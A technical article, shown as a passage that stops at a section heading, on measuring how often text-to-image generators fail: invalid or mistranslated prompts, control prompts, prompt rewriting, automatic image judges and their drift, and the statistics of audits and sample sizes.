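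The distance score doesn't remove duplicates from the finished set, because it never compares prompts for different photographs. To find duplicates, a tester has to compare each prompt with its nearest neighbour in the whole set. Using embeddings for this is risky. Tong and colleagues found that CLIP barely separates "many apples" from "few apples", so a CLIP-based filter could remove prompts that test counting. For prompts built from templates, it is safer to compare the words that fill the slots.

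### Writing control prompts automatically

Take "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium", where the tester suspects that "baseball" makes the generator draw a wooden bat. A program that edits this sentence to make a control prompt can go wrong in several ways:

- "A bat is flying over a ballpark" changes the wording but keeps the cause.
- "A bat is flying over a cricket stadium" replaces the cause with a similar one, since cricket also has bats.
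- "A bat is asleep in a cave" removes the cause, but changes the action and the setting too.

Researchers who study text classifiers face the same problems. They make small edits to a text that should change its correct label, and call the results counterfactuals. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) say in *iFlip* that language models often fail to change the label reliably in one attempt. Their method lets the model revise its edit using feedback, which gave a better balance between changing the label and keeping the edit small. *CREST* (2023) reports that optimising directly for the smallest edit can make the results less valid, fluent and varied. A tester should therefore check that an edit removes the cause before considering how many words it changes.

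In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of edit to image prompts. They used GPT-4o to propose more examples of concept leakage because Rassin and colleagues' hand-written set had only 30 suitable ones. Some were variations on the old prompts. For instance, "A gentleman with a bow in the forest" became "a man wearing a bow in the jungle".

For entirely new prompts, they used a one-word substitution test, which replaces either the affected word or the word suspected of leaking and generates an image from the new prompt. If the word's intended meaning stays the same but the image changes, leakage is a likely explanation. In "2 bishops playing chess", the word "chess" might make the generator draw the bishops as chess pieces instead of clergymen. The test replaces "chess" with "checkers", or "bishops" with "cardinals". The first swap is better because "cardinals"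 can also mean birds, which adds a new ambiguity.

Human annotators then kept only the prompts whose intended meaning they considered fully unambiguous. Finally, Kaplan and colleagues kept the 110 prompts for which the generated image contradicted that meaning. On this set, FLUX.1 schnell showed leakage for 94% of prompts and FLUX.1 dev for 79%. Because the researchers selected the prompts for failure, these figures don't measure how common leakage is.

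With an open generator, a tester can also look for the cause in the text encoder. Kaplan and colleagues generated images of "bats fly" using embeddings computed within the full sentence, then using embeddings of the phrase alone. For 93% of the prompts, the full-sentence embeddings produced the wrong sense and the phrase-only embeddings produced the right one, so the rest of the sentence had distorted the word's embedding. This fits Spingarn and colleagues' finding that image models can work without context in the embeddings.

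Outsiders can't access the embeddings of Google's Nano Banana, so for that generator Kaplan and colleagues wrote a control prompt for each of the 110 prompts, such as one with a football stadium instead of a baseball stadium. They counted leakage when the control image showed the intended meaning of the ambiguous word and the original image didn't. This happened for 26% of the pairs, and for 42% when the ambiguous word came after the misleading one.

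Some of those pairs could occur by chance. Suppose a generator draws the wrong kind of bat in 20% of images, whichever stadium the prompt mentions. With one image per prompt, the original will be wrong and the control right in 0.20 × 0.80 = 16% of pairs, even though the stadium has no effect. The reverse will also happen in 16% of pairs, so subtracting the reverse pairs gives the correct estimate of the stadium's effect, which is zero. A tester should therefore count pairs in both directions, or generate enough images per prompt to compare two failure rates.

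Nano Banana's 26% is also hard to compare with the figures for FLUX because the two were counted differently. Any FLUX image with the wrong meaning counted, but a Nano Banana image with the wrong meaning counted only if the control was right.

Language models can check whether a large set of controls differs in the intended way. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) has 1,831 groups of three prompts: a neutral one, one that follows a stereotype and one that goes against it. Several language models labelled the prompts, both in their groups of three and individually. Depending on the model and the procedure, they recognised between 74.1% and 98.7% of the neutral prompts. Labelling prompts individually is the better test, because the image generator also receives only one prompt at a time. But a language model can recognise the intended difference and still miss an accidental one, such as a change of setting.

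A second control separates the effect of meaning from the effect of word order. *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* groups each sentence with two reorderings of its words, one that changes the meaning and one that keeps it. For example, "a cat on a box and a dog on a mat" could be grouped with "a dog on a box and a cat on a mat", which swaps the animals, and "a dog on a mat and a cat on a box", which doesn't. If a generator's picture changes equally for both reorderings, the generator is reacting to word order rather than meaning.

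### Writing the right questions

A valid prompt can still lead to a false failure if its checking questions are wrong. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, set four rules for these questions:

1. Each question covers one detail. "Is there a blue motorcycle?" breaks this rule, because "no" could mean a missing motorcycle or a red one.
2. The questions cover everything in the prompt and nothing else.
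3. No two questions ask about the same thing, since that would count one detail twice.
4. A question that depends on another comes up only if the first answer is "yes". If there is no motorcycle, nobody should ask whether it is blue.

The last rule matters because models that answer questions about images can give contradictory answers. A model may answer that a picture contains no motorcycle, and then that the motorcycle is blue.

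The DSG method has a language model break the prompt into single facts, turn each fact into a yes-or-no question, and record which questions depend on which. Experts checked the results for 30 prompts. They judged that 96.5% of the questions covered a single detail, compared with 78.5% for TIFA and 3.9% for VQ²A, two earlier methods. No question repeated another in 97.5% of cases, compared with 65.4% for TIFA and 89.5% for VQ²A. All the recorded dependencies were right. Thirty prompts is a small sample, but an automatic check of 160 prompts also found 99% of the dependencies valid.

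A tester still has to decide how to score the skipped questions. Suppose the prompt is "a blue motorcycle next to a door" and the image shows only a door. The question about the motorcycle gets a "no", the one about the door gets a "yes", and the program skips the ones about colour and position. The score is 1 out of 4 if skipped questions count as wrong, and 1 out of 2 if they don't count. This choice doesn't affect the share of prompts that pass every question, because the missing motorcycle already fails the prompt.

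The second rule conflicts with testing for leakage, which needs questions about details the prompt doesn't mention, such as the colour of the fish in "a fish and a gold ingot". DSG works well for finding things the generator left out, but a tester looking for leakage has to add such questions.

Some questions also have no agreed answer, so no judge can settle them. Some of the prompts that Cho and colleagues collected from users of image generators led to questions such as whether a city was "highly detailed" or an image was "8k". People disagreed with the judge model and with one another. For this group of prompts, the judge model gave three generators scores of about 90%, while people gave them 44% to 49%. Other errors by the judge model probably contribute to this gap.

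Prompts containing "no" or "without" need particular care. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "a bridge with no cars on it", for which the automatic questions asked whether there were cars. People who marked the prompt word by word gave all four generators full marks, but three of the generators got only half marks when scored by the answers to the questions.

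### When people disagree about the same images

Wiles and colleagues tested how much a comparison between generators depends on the choice of prompts and on how people are asked to rate the images. Their Gecko benchmark has two sets of about 1,000 prompts each. They drew one set from existing collections and had a language model write most of the other to cover chosen skills. People checked that the prompts in this second set were reasonable, fluent and true to the specification. The team collected more than 100,000 human ratings of images from four generators.

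People rated the images on a scale from 1 to 5, marked each word of the prompt as matching or not, or answered the questions from DSG. The table gives the average ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Prompts | Type of rating | Imagen | Muse | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From existing collections | 1 to 5 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Word by word | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
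| | Questions | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Written for chosen skills | 1 to 5 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| | Word by word | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| | Questions | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

SDXL has the highest average on the first set and Muse on the second, whichever type of rating people used. On the first set, Stable Diffusion 1.5 is close behind SDXL in two rows but comes last when people answer questions. Some of these differences are small, and Muse and SDXL performed similarly on the first set in a significance test.

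Part of the conflict came from prompts that were hard to judge. To rate images for "A bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf", people need to know what a particular Scottish soft drink looks like, and they can reasonably disagree about "a futuristic sculpture". Wiles and colleagues therefore selected "reliable prompts", for which raters mostly agreed across all four generators and all three types of rating. This left 531 prompts from the first set and 725 from the second. On those 725 prompts, the generators ranked in the same order under every type of rating, including a fourth in which people compared two images side by side.

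Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that this selection may remove meaningful prompts and leave easier ones. It could also lower a measured failure rate. People readily agree on a perfect image or a hopeless one, but less readily on one that is nearly right, such as a cat half hidden behind a chair. The selection could therefore remove a clear prompt that often leads to such images. A tester can avoid this by asking two people, before anyone generates an image, to write down what a correct picture must show, and treating the prompt as faulty if their answers conflict.

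### Errors in translated prompts

Automatic steps such as translation can spoil prompts without anyone noticing. *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) introduced CoCo-CroLa, a benchmark that tests whether generators can draw 193 everyday concepts when prompted in seven languages. The benchmark uses machine translation so that languages can be added without experts in each one, but the paper warns that this could introduce errors.

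In *Lost in Translation?*, Saxon, Luo and colleagues (2024) had fluent speakers check the translations in three of the languages. They found possible errors in 4.7% of the Spanish concepts (about 9), 8.8% of the Chinese (about 17) and 12.9% of the Japanese (about 25). The Japanese translation of "rock" meant rock music, and the Chinese translation of "table" meant a data table. A generator that draws a guitarist for the Japanese prompt has followed the prompt correctly, but the benchmark counts the image as a failure.

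These percentages are upper limits, because some of the suggested corrections only concern formality. One correction may hide a real failure. The benchmark translated "flame" into Spanish as "llama", which the reviewers accept is correct, but they suggested "flama" because "llama" is an animal in English. If a generator draws the animal for a Spanish speaker who wants a flame, the tester should count that as a mistake.

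The translation process already combined several translation systems and used BabelNet, a multilingual network of word meanings, to make sure they agreed on the sense. Saxon and colleagues found that BabelNet sometimes reinforced an error. For example, the word for "rock" had the musical sense in Hebrew too, probably because of shared links in the network. An automatic check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the program it checks. The researchers recommend translating whole sentences, such as "watch for falling rocks", since the context makes the intended sense clear. They also removed concepts that nobody could draw, including "history".

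Correcting the translations helped most in languages that a generator already handled well. Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained mainly on text in the Latin alphabet, did not benefit significantly from larger corrections in Japanese or Chinese, but the multilingual generator AltDiffusion did. Bad prompts therefore lower scores most for the generators that should score highest.

### When the system rewrites the prompt

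In many systems, including OpenAI's image tools, a language model revises the prompt before the image model receives it, often making it much longer. A test of such a system measures the two models together.

Kamath and colleagues measured the effect by having GPT-4o rewrite the GenEval 2 prompts. People compared each image with the original prompt, so if the rewriter dropped a detail, an image without that detail could still fail.

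| Generator | Whole prompts right, original wording | Whole prompts right, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 14.0% | 15.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 14.3% | 19.0% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 15.3% | 29.5% |
| BAGEL | 16.0% | 22.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 26.8% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 31.0% | 32.3% |

Rewriting nearly doubled FLUX.1 dev's score and put Qwen-Image ahead of Gemini. Qwen-Image's lead is only 3.5 points, with 400 images per model, so it could be due to chance, but the gains for FLUX.1 dev and Qwen-Image are too large to be.

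When a stronger language model rewrites a prompt, it can do some of the task itself. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-Image-2.5 on GenOlympiad with two rewriters. With PromptEnhancer-32B, a model made for rewriting prompts, the share of prompts passed rose only from 14.9% to 15.1%. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it rose to 33.0%.

The pass rate rose most, from 6.5% to 55.8%, on prompts that require working something out, such as one asking for 23 dice that add up to 131. A likely reason is that GPT-5.6 Sol can choose the numbers in advance, so the image model only has to draw them. On prompts about space and perspective, where words may help less, the pass rate fell from 18.4% to 12.5%.

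Leaving prompt rewriting on shows what users will experience, but switching it off is better for finding the cause of a failure, because rewriting can turn two prompts that differ by one word into paragraphs that differ in dozens of places. If it can't be turned off, the tester can submit each prompt many times and compare the average results. Any difference then shows the effect of the changed word on the whole system, and the saved rewrites can help show where it arose.

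### How invalid prompts change the failure rate

Let F be the failure rate for the valid prompts, v the share of prompts that are invalid, and q the share of images from invalid prompts that the judge marks as failures. If every prompt has the same number of images, the measured rate is

M = (1 − v) × F + v × q.

Suppose the true rate is 5%, and 10% of the prompts are invalid and always count as failures. Then

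M = 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.145,

so the measured rate is 14.5%, almost three times the true one. In a test with 1,000 prompts and one image each, 100 of the 145 reported failures would come from bad prompts.

Invalid prompts don't always fail. CoCo-CroLa's Japanese word for "bike" led AltDiffusion to draw motorcycles, but correcting the word hardly changed the automatic score because the judge couldn't distinguish motorcycles from bicycles. If all the invalid prompts in the example passed, the measured failure rate would be 4.5%. The same 10% of invalid prompts can therefore produce any rate from 4.5% to 14.5%.

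Invalid prompts also make generators look more alike. If a second generator has a true failure rate of 2%, its measured rate in the worst case is 11.8%. The first generator fails 2.5 times as often, but its measured rate is only 1.2 times as high. The distortion is much smaller for common failures, since a true rate of 50% would rise only to 55%.

### How many prompts to check by hand

When a set of prompts is too large to read in full, a tester can check a random sample. If a share v of the prompts is invalid, the chance that a sample of n contains no invalid prompts is (1 − v)^n. For v = 5% and n = 59, this is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. If all 59 prompts are valid, the tester can say with 95% confidence that less than 5% of the whole set is invalid.

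The sample must be larger if the reviewers find invalid prompts. The table gives the smallest sample that supports each limit with 95% confidence.

| Limit on the invalid share | None found | One found | Two found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tester should choose the sample size before starting. Reading more prompts until the numbers look good would make the stated confidence too high.

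Rarer failures require a lower limit on the share of invalid prompts. Suppose the measured failure rate is 6%. If up to 5% of the prompts could be invalid, the true rate could be as low as (0.06 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 1%. Lowering the limit to 1% raises that minimum to (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.99, or about 5%. Checking 59 prompts is enough for a failure that affects half of all images, but a rare failure requires checking several hundred.

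For prompts built from templates, it makes sense to check the word lists first. In a list of 40 objects, one word that can't be drawn invalidates 5% of all prompts with two different objects, and anyone can read 40 words in a minute.

Reviewing only the prompts that failed also saves time, since these include every invalid prompt that raises the failure rate. In the example with 1,000 prompts, reviewers would read 145. Removing the 100 invalid ones leaves 45 failures among 900 prompts, which is the true rate of 5%. Reviewers should see the prompts without the images and mixed with some that passed, because they may be too quick to blame the prompt if they know that every one failed.

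## Judging the images automatically

Once the prompts are valid, a judge has to decide which images are wrong. The central difficulty, according to Kamath and colleagues, is that the prompts must be hard for the image generator but easy for the judge. If they are hard for both, the measured failure rate mixes the generator's mistakes with the judge's.

Such prompts exist because checking a picture is often easier than drawing it. For example, counting six cups is easier than drawing exactly six. But a judge that was good enough for one generation of image models may not be for the next.

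### How the main kinds of judge work

The original GenEval, from 2023, judges images with an object detector and fixed rules. The detector draws a box around each object it finds. It was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and GenEval's prompts only include objects from COCO's categories. To check a count, the rules compare the number of boxes with the requested number. To check a colour, they mask the background and use CLIP, a model that can match images to words, to classify the object's colour. To check a position, they compare the coordinates of two boxes.

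Anyone can inspect such rules, but they are rigid. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table will probably fail because the objects' bounding boxes overlap more than the rules allow. Objects with holes can be assigned the wrong colour because the background shows through.

VQAScore replaces the rules with one yes-or-no question about the whole prompt, such as whether the picture shows "three pink pigs". The score is the probability that an image-reading model assigns to "yes", as in MT2IE. This works for any prompt, but a low score doesn't show what is wrong with the picture.

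TIFA asks several smaller questions, which a language model writes from the prompt. The score is the share of questions that the judge answers as expected. Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues designed for GenEval 2, combines the two ideas. It uses the prompt's template to write one question per atom, and it records the probability of the expected answer instead of a plain yes or no. If p_i is that probability for atom number i, and the prompt has N atoms, an image gets two scores:

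arithmetic mean = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N) / N

geometric mean = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose the prompt is "three pink pigs" and the image shows four. The judge might give 0.98 for pigs, 0.95 for pink and 0.20 for three. The arithmetic mean is 2.13 / 3 = 0.71, and the geometric mean is 0.186^(1/3) = 0.57. Plain TIFA would give 0.67. The arithmetic mean estimates what fraction of the atoms are right. The geometric mean drops further when a single atom is bad, so it is the better guide to whether the whole image is right.

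Kamath and colleagues compared these scores with human labels using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. When all three methods used Qwen3-VL, TIFA reached 91.6%, VQAScore 92.4% and the geometric version of Soft-TIFA 94.5%. VQAScore with GPT-4o reached 91.2%, so in this comparison a well-built set of questions helped more than using a better-known model.

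However, AUROC only measures whether a score puts images in the right order, and a score that does this well can still be misleading as a pass rate. If nine atoms have a probability of 1 and the tenth has 0.2, the image is probably wrong, but its geometric mean is 0.2^(1/10), or about 0.85. On GenEval 2, the average geometric mean for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was 44.6%, but people passed only 31.0% of its prompts. The score was too high for all eight generators. To get a failure rate, a tester has to choose a cut-off between pass and fail, ideally using images that people have labelled.

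Requiring a "yes" for every atom can cause correct images to fail. If the judge wrongly answers "no" for 5% of correct atoms, and these errors are independent, a perfect image of a ten-atom prompt passes only 0.95^10, or about 60%, of the time.

### The GenEval audit and benchmark drift

When GenEval was released, its judge agreed with people on 83% of images. In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues published a new check of this agreement, using images from eight generators released since 2022. Six of the generators also produced images from rewritten prompts, bringing the total to 7,742 images. Three people annotated each image, giving 23,226 annotations. The table shows the results for the original prompts, and the calculation behind the last column is explained below.

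| Generator | Right, according to people | Right, according to GenEval | Expected if the judge errs on 17% of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5% | 44.8% | 45.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6% | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2% | 69.8% | 66.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0% | 69.6% | 67.8% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 73.1% | 62.9% | 65.2% |
| BAGEL | 87.7% | 78.8% | 74.9% |
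| Qwen-Image | 92.4% | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1% | 75.4% | 78.4% |

GenEval marked 24.6% of Gemini's images as failures, but people found failures in only 6.9%. At least 72% of the images it marked as failures were therefore correct. These errors also change the ranking, since Gemini scores 3.4 points below BAGEL on GenEval but 5.4 points above it when people judge the images.

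Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, the growing gap between a fixed judge and human judgement as image generators change. They attribute it to newer generators producing images that no longer look like the ones the detector and CLIP can assess reliably.

Simple arithmetic could explain much of the gap without that. Suppose the judge has always been wrong on 17% of images, as its 83% agreement at release suggests, and errs equally often on correct and incorrect ones. If people accept a share h of a generator's images, the judge will accept

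0.83 × h + 0.17 × (1 − h).

This is the last column of the table, and it comes within four points of GenEval's actual score for all eight generators. With a weak generator, the correct images that the judge rejects and the wrong ones that it accepts roughly cancel out. With a strong generator, there are few wrong images left to accept, so nearly all of the judge's errors are false failures. The widening gap therefore doesn't prove that the judge got worse at assessing individual images, but its scores did become less useful.

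A second experiment gives better evidence that judges go out of date. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore on GenEval 2 with three versions of the Qwen model, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each version separated correct from wrong images well for generators released before it, and progressively worse for later ones. Newer pictures being harder to judge wouldn't explain this pattern, because all three versions should then have declined at the same point. Soft-TIFA declined less, perhaps because a short question about one atom depends less on the style of the whole picture. Kamath and colleagues warn that it could still drift over a longer period.

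*EPIC* rechecked GenEval on newer images in 2026. Its method corrects images from FLUX.2-Klein-9B, and GenEval marked 227 of the corrected images as wrong. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of those (83.7%).

| What the prompt tested | Marked wrong by GenEval | Accepted by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects with a colour each | 90 | 75 (83%) |
| One object's colour | 41 | 29 (71%) |
| Counting | 41 | 35 (85%) |
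| Position | 36 | 32 (89%) |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 (100%) |
| One object | 3 | 3 (100%) |

In one case, the detector counted two apples, but GPT-5.5 accepted the image as showing three. The published scores imply 2,212 images, four for each GenEval prompt. If GPT-5.5 was always right, the failure rate drops from 10.3% to 1.7%. But the audit covered only rejected images, so the lower figure leaves out any failures that GenEval missed. The drop could also be the result of GPT-5.5 judging too leniently.

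### Whether better detectors solve the problem

*SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) uses YOLO-E, a detector that isn't limited to a fixed list of objects and can look for anything named in words. A language model supplies related words, such as "seabird" for "albatross", and matches the detector's labels to the objects in the prompt. To check an attribute, the program cuts each object out of the image and asks a second model an open question, such as what colour the dress is. The question doesn't mention the expected colour, so it can't suggest the answer.

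Four people rated 500 images from 1 to 5. The correlation between SANEval's scores and the rounded average ratings was 0.222, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. GenEval's was −0.030 on the same images. This is a weak improvement, and SANEval's correlation drops to 0.104 without the rounding.

The weak correlation is compatible with a manual check that found 96.6% of 24,012 boxes correct, because the check covered only the boxes that the detector drew. If the detector overlooks one of five cups, all four of its boxes can be correct and the count is still wrong.

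Missed evidence is also the main weakness of the judge in *EPIC*, which combines a 2026 detector with depth estimates and other tools. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed 1,000 of its decisions. When the tools reported that an image met a requirement, they were right 91.7% of the time. But they confirmed only 61.8% of the requirements that images did meet, and only 36.7% of those about actions. They marked the rest as violated or uncertain.

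This strictness suits EPIC, which uses the result to decide whether to keep correcting an image, because a false failure often leads to nothing worse than another attempt. In a test that counted every unconfirmed requirement as a failure, the same judge would greatly inflate the failure rate.

### Which failures a judge can find

An average accuracy can hide large differences between types of failure. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) divides the mistakes of image generators into 27 types, including miscounting, wrong text, impossible physics and distorted hands. The researchers wrote 25 to 30 prompts by hand for each type and generated images with FLUX and four versions of Stable Diffusion. A person labelled whether each of the roughly 3,750 images showed the failure.

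Hayes and colleagues judge each image with two models. Molmo, which reads images, answers a question designed for the type of failure, such as how many apples there are. Llama 3, a language model, then compares the answer with the prompt. Most of the questions don't reveal what the prompt specified. When Molmo was also given the original prompt, it became more likely to judge that the image matched the prompt, and its accuracy fell for some types of failure. VQAScore always includes the prompt in its question.

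One prompt described a person hitting a drum covered in sand, which should make the sand fly up. Only one of the five images showed this. VQAScore gave that image 0.909 but scored two of the wrong images higher, at 0.954 and 0.967. The two-part judge accepted only the correct image.

On average, that judge agreed with people 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore with a cut-off of 0.9. The table shows the types for which Hayes and colleagues discuss agreement in their text. The share of images that people accepted is an average over the five generators.

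| Type of failure | Images people accepted | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0% | Two-part judge close to human level |
| Long text | 0% | Two-part judge close to human level; VQAScore below 30% |
| Short text | 31% | VQAScore below 30% |
| Surreal scenes | 31% | Two-part judge below 50% |
| Colours on the right objects | 84% | VQAScore 84% |

The best results in this table don't show that a judge can tell a correct image from a wrong one. People rejected every counting image and every long-text image, so a judge that rejected everything would agree with them perfectly. They accepted 84% of the colour images, so a judge that accepted everything would match VQAScore's best result.

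The overall average has a similar problem. People rejected about two thirds of all the images, so a judge that rejected every image would agree with them about 67% of the time, as often as the two-part judge does. Hayes and colleagues say they first selected prompts on which at least one generator succeeded and at least one failed, which would probably lower that baseline. But no generator succeeded at counting or long text, so prompts of those two types can't have been selected this way.

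For each type of failure, a tester needs to know how many correct images the judge rejects and how many wrong images it accepts. If a type has no correct images, the tester can add some, for example by editing a picture until it has the right number of objects.

The low score for surreal scenes may be partly due to the labels, since people can disagree about whether a scene is surreal in the right way. Detecting distorted bodies is a clearer weakness. Hayes and colleagues report that models often overlook the distortions or explain them as an optical illusion.

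### Marking the evidence before judging

Some failures are hard to judge at a glance, such as whether a compass needle points at the setting sun. For GenOlympiad, published in October 2026, Hu and colleagues broke such judgements into smaller steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers easy questions, such as whether the picture contains many dice. If any answer is "no", the image scores zero.
2. For most of the hard questions, the program marks the evidence on the image. It might draw a box around each die or extend the compass needle with a line.
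3. Gemini checks the marks. If they are wrong, the program tries again, up to a limit.
4. An ordinary computer program counts the boxes, adds up the dice or tests whether the line meets the sun.

Hu and colleagues tested the evidence marking on 117 hard questions that people had also answered. When Gemini answered directly, it agreed with people on 80 (68.4%). With the evidence marked, it agreed on 107 (91.5%). The method probably works because the judge no longer has to find, count and compare everything in one step, but it needs an average of 59.5 model calls per image.

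Nano Banana Pro, the best image model, scored 23.9% on the 801 prompts under strict scoring, which counts an image only if it passes every hard question. With partial credit for some of the hard questions, it scored 40.0%. GPT-6 Astra, which draws the picture by writing code, reached a strict score of 40.5%, so many of the prompts that image models fail can be satisfied.

The judge's errors are far too rare to explain these low scores. Across all 365 questions in the human study, both easy and hard, it rejected 13 of the 187 answers that people passed (7.0%) and passed 4 of the 178 that people rejected (2.2%).

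That study could catch the judge's wrong answers, but it may have missed faulty questions, because people answered the same questions as the judge. Claude Opus 5 wrote those questions as part of the evaluation program for each prompt. Hu and colleagues also kept prompts on which five generators scored badly, and a faulty evaluation program can lower scores too. They did spot checks by hand and further checks with AI, but some of the prompts that seem hardest may have low scores only because their questions are faulty.

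If the program can't mark the evidence after several attempts, GenOlympiad withholds the result and leaves the image out of the score. This keeps guesses out of the score, but it can bias the comparison between generators. Across 25 models and set-ups, the share of withheld images had a rank correlation of −0.92 with the strict score, so weaker generators tended to have more images withheld.

Here is an invented example with 100 images from each of two generators:

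| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Judged right | 10 | 25 |
| Judged wrong | 60 | 70 |
| Withheld | 30 | 5 |
| Score without the withheld images | 10/70 = 14.3% | 25/95 = 26.3% |
| Score if all withheld images are wrong | 10% | 25% |
| Score if all withheld images are right | 40% | 30% |

If the withheld images are all wrong, leaving them out inflates the weak generator's score much more than the strong one's. Bias in this direction seems likely, because images are sometimes withheld when their objects are unrecognisable or not the expected ones. But images are also withheld when their objects are small or overlap, and a correct picture of 35 small objects may be harder to mark than a wrong picture of ten large ones. In the invented example, the withheld images could even reverse the ranking.

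Hu and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that stronger models draw objects that are easier to mark. That may be true, but it doesn't remove the bias. It is safest to have people judge the withheld images. If there are too many to judge, a tester can publish the lowest and highest possible scores, as in the last two rows.

### Whether judges and generators share blind spots

A judge is least useful when it misses the same things as the generator, which could happen if both learned from similar pictures and captions. *AMVICC* (Basappa, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compared models that read images with image generators on matching tasks. It took 300 questions about pairs of similar pictures from MMVP, an existing test of models that read images, and turned each into a prompt for an image generator. For instance, a question about whether a dog faces right could become a request for a dog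 facing right.

Eleven models answered the questions. DALL-E 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated images from the prompts, and people graded the images. The table gives the average accuracy and number of questions in each category. The number of questions is also the number of prompts.

| Category | Number | Models that read images | Image generators |
|---|---|---|---|
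| Presence of a feature | 70 | 89.9% | 76.2% |
| Colour and appearance | 28 | 87.7% | 88.1% |
| Structure | 30 | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| Text | 14 | 82.4% | 64.3% |
| State or condition | 54 | 78.6% | 75.9% |
| Viewpoint | 18 | 77.8% | 87.0% |
| Counting | 24 | 75.2% | 63.9% |
| Position | 32 | 74.8% | 69.8% |
| Direction | 30 | 74.0% | 73.3% |

Both kinds of model did badly on counting, position and direction, and well on colour. They differed on text, which was much harder to draw than to read, and on viewpoint, which was harder to read. The rank correlation between the last two columns is about 0.53, which could easily be due to chance with only nine categories.

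Text is probably a good subject for automatic testing, because it is hard to generate but comparatively easy to judge. Counting is riskier to judge, so it makes sense to mark the objects before counting them.

But the comparison is only indirect evidence of how well the models would judge generated images, because they answered questions about MMVP's pictures instead. A judge and a generator could both be bad at counting but make mistakes on different images, and the judge would then catch most of the generator's errors. A direct test would be to have the eleven models grade the generated pictures and compare their grades with the human ones. Basappa and colleagues used human graders because they considered such models unreliable at this task.

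The models also differ in ways the averages don't show. Llama 4 Maverick got 95.8% of the counting questions right but 71.9% of those about position, while Llama 3.2 90B got 83.3% and 90.6%. A tester interested in counts would therefore want a different judge from one interested in positions. The weakest model scored 50% on counting.

A judge might also favour generators from its own company. GenOlympiad's judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash, and another Google model, Nano Banana Pro, ranked first among the image models. Hu and colleagues also ran the human-study questions with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 and GPT-4.1, and each agreed with Gemini on 96.7% of them. Favouritism therefore probably doesn't explain Nano Banana Pro's lead of almost nine points. All three judges could still make the same mistakes, which only the human answers could reveal.

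### Choosing a judge and checking it again

The best judge depends on the failure. In one experiment, *EPIC* replaced the detector and other tools with a language model that reads images. The share of correct counts in the final pictures fell from 85.0% to 78.0%, while the share of correct attributes rose from 92.2% to 93.7%. A detector therefore seems a good choice for counts, and a language model for colours and materials. Marking the evidence is probably worth the effort for failures that take several steps to see.

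A tester should try any type of judge on images with known mistakes. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (2024) does this with sets of images that contain more and more errors for the same prompt. A good judge should give lower scores to the images with more errors. TIFA and similar methods did not do significantly better than CLIPScore, a simple measure of how closely CLIP matches an image to its prompt, especially on mistakes that generators had made naturally. Current models that read images are much stronger, but the test is still useful.

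The judge can also be tested without generating new images. A tester takes a picture that people agree shows three pink pigs and asks the judge separately whether it shows three pink pigs, four pink pigs, or three green pigs. If the judge answers "yes" to the first two, its counts can't be trusted. A program can easily generate the wrong prompts by changing one slot in a template.

Another option is to train a judge on human labels. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, criticise the habit of relying on a single model that hasn't been trained for judging, because its biases directly affect the scores. They trained their own judge on labels from 80 annotators with art-school backgrounds, with at least three reviews per image. Its rankings correlated at 0.92 with those of experts. This is encouraging for comparing generators, but a judge can rank them correctly and still give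 all of them the wrong failure rate.

Kamath and colleagues recommend open models as judges, because a company can change or withdraw a closed model and make old results impossible to reproduce. Even an open judge that stays the same can become less accurate on new generators or new kinds of prompts, so it needs a new audit whenever the tester adds either.

For such an audit, people should label a random sample of the images the judge accepted and another of those it rejected, without seeing its verdicts. Checking only the rejected images, as in the EPIC audit, can't reveal missed failures. Each generator needs its own samples, since an error rate measured on Stable Diffusion 2.1 may not hold for Gemini. With the results, auditors can tell whether the judge is still usable and correct the measured failure rate.

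If the judge is no longer good enough, the tester has to replace it, which breaks the comparison with earlier results. Saving every generated image solves this, because the new judge can then score the old images, and any change in their failure rate must come from the judge.

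## Turning judged images into a failure rate

The judge produces a list of verdicts, each for one prompt and one seed. The share of failures is easy to calculate, but estimating how far it may be from the true failure rate takes more care and depends first on what counts as one observation.

### Why 204 images are not 204 observations

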